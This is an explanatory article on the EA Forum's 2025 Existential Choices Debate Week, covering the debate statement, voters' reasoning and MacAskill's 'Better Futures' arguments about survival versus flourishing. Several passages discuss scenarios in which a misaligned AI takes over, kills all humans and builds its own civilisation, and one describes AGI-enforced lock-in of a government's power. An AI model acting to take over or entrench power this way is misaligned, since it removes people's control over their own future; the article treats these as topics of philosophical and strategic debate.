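# The EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week: preventing extinction or improving the future

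## The question, its wording and the votes

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) held the Existential Choices Debate Week, a public debate, from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants debated whether the best way to help the long-run future is to make it less likely that intelligent life from Earth dies out, or to make the future go better if it survives. They voted on a sliding scale, wrote posts and questioned five guests, including the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. That August, MacAskill argued for improving the future in "Better Futures", a series of essays from the research group Forethought.

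Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them debate on the EA Forum, which an online team at the Centre for Effective Altruism runs (Cheng, 2025, *EA Forum update (June 2025)*). Some of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill defends this view in *What We Owe the Future*. The usual argument is that far more people, or other minds, may live after us than are alive today, so even a small improvement in their prospects could matter a great deal.

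Toby Tremlett, who organised the Forum's events, had noticed that people there used the word "longtermism" less than they once did. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) partly accepted the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that people who want to stop everyone from dying can simply say so, without needing philosophy to back it up. But Tremlett thought common-sense morality made a less ready case for projects aimed at "trajectory change", a better course for a future that will happen anyway, and that these projects would go undiscussed if nobody discussed longtermism. Meanwhile, people had begun to use phrases like "post-AGI governance", meaning the governance of a world that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), and were trying to get such projects started. Tremlett wanted the Forum to ask whether these projects were a tangent or a necessity.

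### The statement and its footnotes

The debate statement was: "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ..." Agreeing meant favouring work to prevent extinction. Tremlett attached three important footnotes to the statement.

Tremlett used "on the margin" to mean where the next talented person or funder would do the most good if they had no preference of their own. A voter could therefore consider extinction the gravest threat and still disagree with the statement, if they believed that plenty of capable people already work on it and a newcomer would achieve more elsewhere. Effective altruists discuss such judgements in terms of tractability (how much progress extra effort produces) and neglectedness (how little effort a problem now gets). Tremlett admitted that including tractability made the debate harder, but he thought it also made the answer more useful.

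He used "our" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, because he thought most of the value we can expect from the future probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds, such as AI systems whose experiences matter morally. If humans went extinct but these minds survived, most of that value would remain.

The last footnote limited "increasing the value of futures where we survive" to means other than reducing extinction risk. Preventing extinction is also a way to make the future more valuable, so without this limit, someone who thought it was the best way might have had to vote neutral. Tremlett wanted that person to vote "strong agree", so he treated the two kinds of work as mutually exclusive.

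The rule is easier to apply to reasons for doing work than to the work itself. In a comment on *Announcing*, a reader pointed out that preventing an AI takeover might be the best way both to prevent extinction and to improve the future. The commenter compared this to avoiding a serious car crash, which is worth doing both because you might die and because you might survive in a much worse state. The commenter proposed asking instead whether extinction work is the work that most increases the future's value. Tremlett kept his wording, partly because people might already be relying on it for their essays. He advised voters to consider why preventing a takeover matters. They should vote agree if it matters mostly because it averts extinction, and disagree if it matters mostly for some other reason, such as keeping the future under more democratic human control. This advice was workable, but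 many voters had probably never separated these motives before.

Tremlett also warned against confusing extinction with existential risk, the risk of permanently losing most of the future's value. Extinction is one way to lose that value, and his other examples were a future full of suffering, rule by an immortal dictator, and endless pre-industrial scarcity. Longtermists use the term "lock-in" for an event that fixes a set of values or institutions in place for a very long time, and a locked-in future could be worse than no future at all. For the debate week, preventing such futures counted as increasing the value of survival. A campaigner against permanent tyranny therefore belonged at the "disagree" end, even if she saw her work as reducing existential risk.

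The debate statement put extinction and permanent dictatorship on opposite sides, although longtermists were used to grouping them together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which Tremlett included in his reading list, is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under that rule, extinction and permanent dictatorship both count as existential disasters.

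### How the week worked

A banner on the Forum's front page showed an axis from "strong disagree" to "strong agree". Users placed their avatar on it and could attach a comment, which also appeared in a discussion thread beside their first and latest votes. It was the third debate week Tremlett had run, after one on the welfare of AI systems and one comparing animal welfare with global health. Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic, I'll run one*, later wrote that a good statement is one on which the average reader has no knee-jerk opinion and the Forum is likely to split. He thought the animal welfare week had come rather close to too much agreement.

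Users could also write posts. The EA Forum's tag page, *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), lists sixteen, including three that Tremlett wrote to run the event. The others include essays that MacAskill and another guest, Tyler John, posted on the opening day.

The new element was a written symposium, two hours long, on the afternoon of Monday 17 March. Any user could post a question or a consideration, and the guests answered in the comments. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, introduced the five:

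- William MacAskill, associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, senior research fellow at Forethought and a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser whose doctoral dissertation covered the case for moral trajectory change.
- Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who has written on moral uncertainty, risks of vast suffering and person-affecting views (roughly, views on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone).
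- Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.
- Greg Colbourn, a donor to and advocate for PauseAI, which campaigns for a global moratorium on building more advanced AI.

### What counts as extinction if AI takes over

MacAskill expected the word "extinction" to confuse people, and he distinguished two senses. Human extinction means that no member of the human lineage is left, and he counted descendant species, post-humans and uploads (people whose minds run on computers) as members. Total extinction means that no Earth-originating intelligent life is left. Human extinction can happen without total extinction. An AI might take over and build a lasting civilisation, or another animal might evolve higher intelligence after humans are gone. MacAskill gave the example of a gorilla civilisation.

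The debate statement concerned total extinction, which affects how work on AI safety is classified. If an AI system killed every human and went on to build its own civilisation, humans would be extinct but Earth-originating intelligence would not, so this would be a future in which "we" survive. Most work on AI safety aims to prevent takeovers of roughly this kind. Under the footnote, it therefore counts as raising the value of futures where we survive, which is nearly the reverse of how people in the field usually present it. MacAskill thought the definition was the cleanest available, but predicted that few people who properly understood the prompt would vote for it. The researcher Fin Moorhouse made a similar point in Tremlett's symposium. He struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors, and suspected that most work on existential risk was not, in practice, aimed at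 preventing extinction as the statement defined it.

To get at the disagreements that the statement hid, MacAskill divided the field into four activities:

- **A future at all:** making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future.
- **Better human futures:** improving the futures that humans control.
- **Better AI futures:** improving the futures that AI controls, for instance by making it likelier that a misaligned AI does something worthwhile with the world after it has taken over.
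- **More human futures:** making it likelier that humans end up in control.

He expected more interesting disagreement about which of the four should come first than about whether "a future at all" beats the other three. He suggested that people name their own first choice. A commenter replied that a realistic project will often serve several of the four at once, but still thought it worth asking which one a plan should aim for.

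The footnote also left unclear how to treat an AI that is intelligent but feels nothing. In an edit to *Announcing*, Tremlett had already ruled that it would not be extinction if conscious AI systems killed all the humans and then led good lives, and he called this result "a feature not a bug". During the symposium, he added that he considered a world with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems one of the key extinction scenarios. He repeated the point in the discussion thread the next day and said he might edit the footnote to match. The table shows what the change would do.

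| What happens | Human extinction? | Total extinction, by the footnote's wording? | Extinction, with Tremlett's clarification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no intelligent species evolves again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills all humans; its civilisation is conscious and flourishing | Yes | No | No |
| AI kills all humans; its civilisation has no conscious minds | Yes | No, if AI counts as "life" | Yes |
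| Humans survive under a permanent dictatorship | No | No | No |

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a Forum user who had voted "disagree", objected that the clarification built a judgement about what is morally valuable into the question. Moral realists, who hold that there are facts about value, might accept that, but anti-realists could disagree indefinitely about which worlds counted as extinct. He also asked whether an AI civilisation that is worthless except for a little moral value in some subcomponent would count as survival. This seems the harder of his two objections to fix, because any threshold for "enough" value would be another moral judgement.

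Cotton-Barratt suggested using MacAskill's four activities instead, with "a future at all" and "more human futures" on one side and "better human futures" and "better AI futures" on the other. This puts preventing AI takeover back beside preventing extinction, where most newcomers would look for it, and lets people vote without deciding whether an AI is conscious. In the symposium, John suggested a similar choice between working to keep humans in final control of AI and working to make sure that humans do good things with that control. He called his version far from perfect. The thread's footnote kept its original wording.

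### The votes

*Best of*, the Forum's round-up of the week, showed the final vote. The mean and the number of voters have not been found; neither is in the announcement, the discussion thread or Cheng's June update. Tremlett's *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (2024) reported over 558 voters for the first of his debate weeks, but turnout in March 2025 may have been quite different. Tallying the comments would be a poor substitute for the missing figures, since people who explain their votes in public are self-selected.

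The comments collected in Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*, still help explain individual votes. A user named Bella voted 29% agree, mostly because she thought improving futures where we survive was not very tractable. Alistair Stewart, at 93% disagree, thought that making people happy was valuable but that creating happy people probably was not. Angelina Li felt extremely unsure and voted slightly against because some projects for improving the future looked very neglected. Tejas Subramaniam stayed close to the centre, chiefly because much of the existential risk from AI seemed to him to involve disempowering humanity without killing everyone, so alignment work would help both to prevent extinction and to improve the future. John said he was compressing two major dimensions into one.

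A vote near the middle of the slider could mean several things. Subramaniam's vote reflected an overlap between the two sides. David Mathers wrote that he had no idea. Darren McKee thought the question was a false dichotomy, and jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, doubted that it had much practical use. An average would combine all of these with the votes of people who had weighed both sides and found them about equal.

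Misreadings are a bigger problem for interpreting a total. William Kiely complained in Tremlett's thread that the second footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning. He chose to ignore it, so his "fairly strongly agree" is about human extinction. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing because existential risk is much broader than extinction risk, but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had said "existential" and "thrive". Stephen McAleese explained his vote by saying that avoiding existential risk was the most important thing. Maxime Riché replied that a misaligned AI that survived its own takeover would count as "no extinction". Donders and McAleese both put existential risk first, but only Donders's comment shows that he had noticed the statement was about extinction instead.

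Cotton-Barratt voted "disagree", although he had written that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. Robi Rahman supposed that Cotton-Barratt had read the scale backwards. Tremlett explained that the vote was right, because Cotton-Barratt expected most AI catastrophes to leave some Earth-originating intelligence in existence and so counted preventing them as improving the future. Colbourn was at least as worried about AI, but he argued for prioritizing extinction prevention because he believed that an AI that wiped us out would not matter morally. Both men would direct additional work to much the same problem. Their positions on the slider differ largely because of their forecasts about the AI that might replace us, which voters could not record on the slider.

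Colbourn wrote that the answers carried little information unless one also knew how likely each voter thought extinction was. He suspected that many on the "disagree" side would switch if they shared his estimate of the danger. He wanted a short survey alongside the vote, asking voters to estimate the chance of extinction over periods from five years to a hundred, and the chance that AI successors would be morally valuable.

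## The case for improving the futures in which we survive

MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays rest on a model in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S, for "Surviving", is the probability that we get through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value. F, for "Flourishing", is how good we should expect the future to be if we do, as a fraction of the best future we could feasibly reach.

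In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill works through the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own estimates. The future is then worth 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise S to 1 and the total to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise F to 1 and the total to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. For small changes the ratio is 8, since one percentage point of F adds 0.008 and one point of S adds 0.001.

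The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. The ratio between the two gaps is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. With S at 0.65 and F at 0.5 it is only 1.9, and with S at 0.99 and F at 0.01 it is 9,801. MacAskill told a reader of his launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, that if F is 10% the argument holds as long as the risk is below 90%, though it gets a lot weaker as the risk rises. At that value of F, the two gaps are almost exactly equal for Colbourn, who thinks it about 90% likely that misaligned AI will wipe out the biosphere this century.

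The model compares the scale of the two problems but not how hard it is to make progress on them. If raising F by a point took ten times as much effort as raising S by a point, work on survival would be the better choice despite the ratio of 8. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He does think better-futures work is more neglected, and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essays, gives a rough guess of 10 to 100 times. People already want to stay alive. At the US government's figure of about $10 million per statistical life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by a tenth of a percentage point. Few people have a comparable wish to see distant galaxies put to good use.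 In the symposium, Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for small safety decisions could be applied to a catastrophe of that size, but the contrast hardly depends on the dollar figure.

"Surviving" also requires more in the model than in the debate statement. The supplement counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so an AI takeover that leads to a worthless future is a failure to survive, like extinction. The debate statement counted preventing such a takeover as improving the future. If 3 of the 20 percentage points of risk are total extinction (MacAskill guessed 1% to 5% in the symposium) and the other 17 are takeovers worth nothing, then under the debate's definition S becomes 0.97, F falls to about 0.082, and the ratio between the gaps rises from 36 to about 360. The debate's wording thus makes the case for improving the future look stronger,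 partly by moving ordinary alignment work into it.

Forethought adds that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also be those with the worst prospects if they survive. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they did so in the badly run world. The expected F of a rescued world is then 1.9%, so preventing catastrophes is worth about a fifth of what it would be if F and risk were unrelated. The correlation could also run the other way. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, they might make both a takeover and a very good future more likely. Forethought finds this less persuasive but admits that the matter is debatable.

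### Why F might be low

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if humanity survived, grew rich and stopped fighting wars, it could easily miss nine-tenths of the value it could have had, which most people would not expect. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and think only a narrow range of futures qualifies.

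They first point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, which often did not look wrong at the time, even to the victims. During the debate week, MacAskill had warned in *Moral error as an existential risk* that a future civilisation could make the same kind of mistake, wholeheartedly endorsing a way of life that loses most of the available value. Its errors might also be harder to correct than past ones. People who suffered discrimination could protest and organise, but someone could design digital minds never to complain, and people who never come to exist cannot object.

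Digital minds show how hard it is to find a safe option. If their owners are allowed to treat them however they like, a vast population might live far worse than it could have. If digital minds get full voting rights, they may multiply until they outvote everyone else, and anyone who prizes distinctively human values would then count most of the future as lost. People might instead fill the future with machines that do nothing but feel constant bliss. That may be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but it is close to worthless if friendship, knowledge and achievement matter too.

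Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw can greatly reduce the future's value. In the model, that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. The average future is thus worth about a fifteenth of an exceptionally good one. But this result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably also more likely to distribute resources well, and the more the factors move together, the less often a single failure ruins an otherwise excellent future.

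A further reason applies to moral views that are linear in resources, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. The part of the universe we could affect holds about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even using all of these resources is not enough if some uses are far better than others.

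Tyler John's *Power Laws of Value*, also from the debate week, builds on that last possibility. If value follows a power law, a few of the things we could create are worth vastly more than nearly everything else, and people who fill the universe with what they happen to like will miss almost all the value. If value is spread more evenly, most of what humans want is worth about the same, and survival secures much of the possible value.

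In Tremlett's symposium, John estimated that a spacefaring civilisation would by default attain around 0.0001% of all possible value. He expected our descendants to use nearly all the energy in the universe, but mostly on copies of human brains or on digital slaves, which he considered inefficient ways to produce value. On this estimate, preventing extinction would be worth a millionth of the best possible cosmos, while raising the chance of optimising 1% of the universe by one percentage point would be worth a hundred times as much. John warned that he could not justify these numbers well. They are also hard to fit into MacAskill's model, because a civilisation bound to end up with 0.0001% of the value has not "survived" by the supplement's definition.

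MacAskill asked whether John really thought that people with his values would control no more than a millionth of future resources. If John meant instead that everyone else would settle on something subtly but ruinously different, MacAskill asked whether John would prefer a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of arranging the universe himself to letting MacAskill arrange it as MacAskill thought best. He also asked whether John should fear his own values of the following year. John accepted most of this. He thought he might be the only person with exactly his values, and he did worry that they would change.

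But he made a concession when MacAskill asked about uncertainty. John allowed a 1 in 30 chance that hedonistic consequentialists who know the facts end up wanting much the same things, and supposed that 1 in 20 powerful people might come to share that outlook. He had made these numbers up as well, but multiplying them gives his side an expected 1/600 of all resources, more than 1,600 times his original estimate. This seems to be a general problem with extremely low values of F, because even a small credence in a much more optimistic story largely determines the average.

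### Whether value has an upper limit

F could be high if extra resources stop adding value before all the resources are used. MacAskill presented the case for this in the symposium by describing "Common-sense Eutopia". A very large and very happy population has complete scientific knowledge, no wars and a restored Earth, and its members can do almost anything that does not harm others. But they never leave the solar system, and their society ends in about five billion years.

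We could affect about 10²² stars, so on a linear view Common-sense Eutopia achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. Philosophers usually define such quantities through gambles, so the linear view implies that a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society across all the stars, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed Common-sense Eutopia. MacAskill called this "wild" and thought it the most problematic issue for classical utilitarianism. He also found gambles with larger probabilities problematic, such as accepting a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a Common-sense Eutopia twenty times the size.

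If such a society is already most of the way to the upper limit, the case for better futures weakens or reverses. With F at 0.9 and S at 0.8, raising S to 1 gains 0.18, while raising F to 1 gains only 0.08. John objected that a limit at, say, a trillion people would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". MacAskill agreed that views with diminishing value also have serious problems, and said he had no positive view that excited him.

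*No Easy Eutopia* argues that a limit rarely helps. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, our contribution is so small relative to the total that the view is nearly linear in practice. If the limit instead applies to the difference we make, and the view scores good and bad things separately before adding them up, then one part in 10²² of a universe-wide civilisation going badly, which amounts to a whole star system of bad things, would cancel more than half of the achievable value. A view that nets good against bad before applying the limit avoids this, but has another odd result. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to offset them would be as good as extinction, yet adding one Common-sense Eutopia around a single star would make that whole future mostly great.

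Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of moral views makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and that those views are not very plausible. They may be right that the range is narrow, but that doesn't settle how plausible each view is. Someone who finds the 1 in 10²² gamble absurd can reasonably accept an odd result about a million galaxies of misery.

The essay also tries an equally weighted average of three views. On one, which is unbounded, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the other two, which are bounded, it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.533. If survival reliably led to such a utopia, the ratio of 36 in the basic model would fall to about 3.5. But the average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally important on every view. Forethought prefers methods that give unbounded views more weight,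 though it concedes that comparisons between views are "very thorny".

### Agreement and trade

People might also reach a narrow target by aiming at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They first ask whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and act on it.

People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and attitudes to slavery and women's rights have improved, which gives some reason for hope. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people may stop agreeing once they have plenty of both and must decide what to do with them. And we judge past changes by the values those changes gave us, so they are bound to look like progress.

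Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people would still have to want the advice. If there are objective moral facts, they may seem so alien that few people would act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have no particular reason to reach the same answer. Even two convinced utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and therefore about what to build across the galaxies. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

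In the symposium, a user named OscarD suggested more hopefully that very rational post-humans might treat their own intuitions as weak evidence and defer to a survey of everyone's views. St Jules, who thinks there are no objective moral facts, expected people to agree that needless suffering is bad but to keep disagreeing about much else, including population ethics. Tremlett worried that the beliefs everyone ends up sharing might be those that require followers to convert others and reject rival beliefs.

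Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works much less well between groups that all want as many resources as they can get but would use them differently. It also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values. Threats are another danger, because someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. On views that weigh bad things heavily, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value.

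The possibility of trade still raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it at less than 1% of what it might be, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%. The 0.1 in his model is therefore the top of his range, and using 0.05 instead raises the ratio from 36 to 76.

In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wrote that the essays "pretty dramatically" changed his mind about the best thing to do, and disclosed that he now works for Forethought. Even if the essays are right that we will probably miss a near-best future, one reason to aim for it is that getting closer also has value. In the model, moving F from 10% to 20% is worth as much as moving it from 80% to 90%. MacAskill would aim for "viatopia" rather than a particular utopia. Viatopia is a condition in which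 society can still guide itself to a near-best future, with many options open and careful reflection behind its big decisions.

### Making people happy or making happy people

Michael St Jules's case for improving the future does not depend on F being low. He summed up his view with the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people." He held that creating a happy person does not make things better for that person's own sake, but that if people are going to exist, it matters how their lives go.

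On this view, preventing extinction benefits the people who would otherwise die in it, who number only in the billions. If we survive, an astronomical number of people and other minds may follow, and their welfare will then matter. St Jules therefore prioritized improving their lives over ensuring they exist.

MacAskill objected that almost anything we do now changes who is born later, so we would not be benefiting any particular future person. St Jules conceded this for strict person-affecting views but pointed to "wide" versions. On these views, if Alice would have a better life than Bob, it is better for Alice to exist than for Bob to exist, but it need not be better for either to exist than for neither to exist.

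Andreas Mogensen thought the arguments against such neutrality about creating happy people were extremely strong. He gave one that he believed came from the philosopher Teru Thomas. It compares four outcomes. The numbers show each person's welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
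| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B seems clearly better than A, since it replaces a life not worth living with two that are. B and C are equally good, because they contain the same number of people at the same levels of welfare. C and D contain the same three people and have the same total welfare, 9. Mogensen mistakenly said that D had more and was therefore better, but his argument works as long as D is at least as good as C. D is then at least as good as B, and so better than A. But D differs from A only by adding person 3, who has a happy life, and under neutrality this cannot make things better. Anyone who keeps neutrality must therefore deny that B is better than A, which Mogensen considered absurd.

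The tie between C and D can be disputed. Someone who gives extra weight to bad lives would rank C above D, because person 2 is at −2 in D. If person 3's welfare were raised from 6 to 60, most such people would no longer rank C above D, and neutrality would still imply that D is not better than A. Only someone who thinks that no amount of happiness for one person can make up for another's bad life could still rank C higher.

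St Jules found the example "pretty compelling" but drew a different lesson from it. He doubted that there was any such thing as "the good", a single ranking of outcomes, and cared first about what is better or worse for someone. He was also willing to let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which others were available, which blocks the chain from A to D. Mogensen replied that the four outcomes might happen without anyone choosing among them, leaving no set of options for the ranking to depend on. St Jules said he might apply the same rules even then. Another participant, Lukas Gloor, argued that D can be better than C only once the people in them exist, and that before then either choice is defensible. These replies are consistent, but they give up a lot to keep a slogan, namely the ordinary idea that one outcome can just be better than another.

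One can reject neutrality without accepting the total view, on which adding happy people always makes things better in proportion to their number. In Tremlett's discussion thread, a voter called Tax Geek placed no moral value on the lives that might fill an extra century before extinction, and said that he did not hold the total view. David Mathers answered that future good lives also have value on other views. On one such view, each additional happy life adds less value than the last but always adds some.

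### Voters who feared a bad future

The basic model assumes F is positive. If F is negative, raising S makes things worse, while raising F still makes them better. For example, if S is 0.8 and F is −0.1, raising S by 0.01 lowers expected value by 0.001, while raising F by 0.01 increases it by 0.008.

Several voters thought we might be in this position. Charlie Harrison wrote that the future could be really bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. CanaanZhou, a negative utilitarian, held that only reducing suffering matters. JoA thought reducing existential risk was probably harmful, since both human and AI futures could contain immensely more suffering than the world today. But JoA was unsure how much anyone could improve those futures, and worried that animals might go on suffering for millions of years after we were gone.

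John Salter thought the far future would be bad on average, and that reducing extinction risk would therefore only increase the harm. Colbourn asked why he didn't work to increase the risk instead. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. St Jules pointed out that someone with Salter's beliefs could still, without breaking such rules, try to persuade others that preventing extinction does harm. The exchange shows that Salter's conclusion is uncomfortable, but it doesn't address whether his forecast is right.

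Other participants disputed the forecast. The voter zdgroff thought the future's value was positive, though not robustly so, partly because a civilisation that can spread through space should find it not much harder to spread happiness too. In Forethought's introductory essay, MacAskill says suffering should get more weight than happiness, perhaps four to ten times as much. But he expects people to create terrible things less often than they pass up wonderful ones, and he doubts anyone has found tractable ways to prevent vast suffering. He therefore leans towards pursuing the best futures over preventing the worst, though he is "far from certain".

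Tyler John reached a similar priority in the symposium because he expected very little of our descendants' energy to go towards suffering. He was less comfortable about the extremes, where most of the value lies under his own theory. He wrote that maximising pleasure didn't excite him, but that maximising suffering sounded "pretty awful".

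## The case for preventing extinction first

Some voters who put extinction first accepted much of what MacAskill says about the stakes. In Tremlett's discussion thread, the user Buck wrote that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Mjreard agreed that the first percentage point of possible value is worth no more than the ninety-ninth, but thought that people overrate how well they can predict the effects of their actions, and that extinction may be one of very few events whose effects last.

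### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Andreas Mogensen made a similar argument in Tremlett's symposium. Extinction is permanent, but values and institutions are much less "sticky", so the effect of nudging them towards the best possible future may fade as later generations change them again. The exception would be a lock-in event, and Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures depended on expecting one soon.

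The argument also requires survival to last, because otherwise preventing extinction only delays it. Mogensen noted that the argument relies on a "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if we survive this period. If the risk were instead 20% in every century, we would survive four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. The gain would also be one century at any other constant level of risk.

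Whatever ends the time of perils must therefore keep civilisation safe for a very long time. Some things that might do this, such as a world government that relies on AI, could also preserve a set of values. Others, such as spreading civilisation over many stars, could make it very hard to destroy while still letting its values change.

MacAskill replied to Mogensen that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, especially total extinction. He expected it to happen either because AGI would enforce institutions or because star systems would be easier to defend than to attack. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said that a lot depends on what "lock-in" means and that he hadn't thought about it much.

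MacAskill gives his full reply in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when our uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. A society can keep changing after that point. MacAskill compares the process to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

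The most detailed mechanism in the essay is a constitution that an AGI enforces. A dominant government would train an AGI to uphold the constitution, then build military and police robots that obey it and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. Later versions would learn and change, so the government would reload the original from time to time to check that their goals still matched. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

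Death has also limited how long rulers and their values last. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, MacAskill writes, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even rulers who died could design successors who shared their views. If settlers can easily defend a star system, whoever arrives first may keep it indefinitely. The Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so settlers could divide up these star systems soon after an intelligence explosion.

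A government might hold power indefinitely without planning that far ahead. If it can secure its power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Overall, he expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

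The essay makes a good case that values could last, but it explains less about how someone without much power today could influence which values do. In the symposium, MacAskill described a "billiards dynamic", in which work on issues such as digital rights or space governance has its long-term effect by influencing a later lock-in event. The effects of that work would have to last until the event. NickLaing, a voter who thought trajectory change was a "pipe dream", expected the effects of future-focused work to shrink exponentially and be almost meaningless after twenty years. If the effects halved every five years, a quarter would remain after ten years, 6% after twenty and a thousandth after fifty. So even on Laing's assumption, the work could matter if lock-in is close.

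MacAskill also argues that sceptics about steering the future can't rely on a common reason for preventing AI takeover. The AI would probably build a civilisation, so calling a takeover bad for the long run means judging that this civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge whether, for example, American or Chinese hegemony would lead to a better future. One possible reason is that the two human futures are more alike than a human future and an AI one. MacAskill replies that human futures probably differ enormously in value too, but large differences can still be hard to predict.

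### Leaving the choice to our descendants

Tremlett favoured preventing extinction partly because he distrusted his own picture of a good future. He wrote in the discussion thread that a vision he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. He thought most moral views, though not all, recommend preventing extinction, and he had seen no other idea for shaping the future with such wide support. Ozzie Gooen worried that a lot of work to improve the future looks zero-sum. For example, if utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe, everyone else gets 5% less.

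Much of this agreement is that people should not be killed, but under the debate's definition, most work to stop an AI from killing people counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction.

Several voters wanted to leave the work of improving the future to later generations. A user named quinn felt more comfortable passing the responsibility to "wiser successors", and Thibaud Veron expected that if we avoid extinction, plenty of people will have time to look after humanity's future. A related argument, based on "option value", is that if we are unsure whether the future will be good, we should keep civilisation going, because our descendants can learn more and shut it down if they need to, but nobody can reverse extinction.

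*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a Forum post on Tremlett's reading list, replies that people in a terrible future are unlikely to be able or willing to stop it. If they could reflect carefully and coordinate to end their civilisation, it would probably not have become so terrible.

Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, so its expected value is 2. If our descendants would always shut down a bad future, leaving it worth 0, the expected value rises to 6. If they would do so in only one out of twenty bad futures, it rises to 2.2.

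Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expect most of the bad in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would, so they consider the option value of preventing extinction small. They still think that preventing extinction is good. Lukas Gloor, whom the option-value post also quotes, argues that leaving everything to later reflection protects us only if thoughtful altruists end up in control, and in that case they will already have averted most bad futures. But he grants that option value makes extinction risk "quite a bit" more important. Our descendants will know more than we do and may discover considerations that change which futures we should fear.

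One commenter on the post went further and doubted that even careful human reflection would help. Many people have values the commenter finds horrifying, such as strong norms of retribution. The commenter compared humanity's reflection to a paperclip-making AI considering whether its paperclips should be green or blue.

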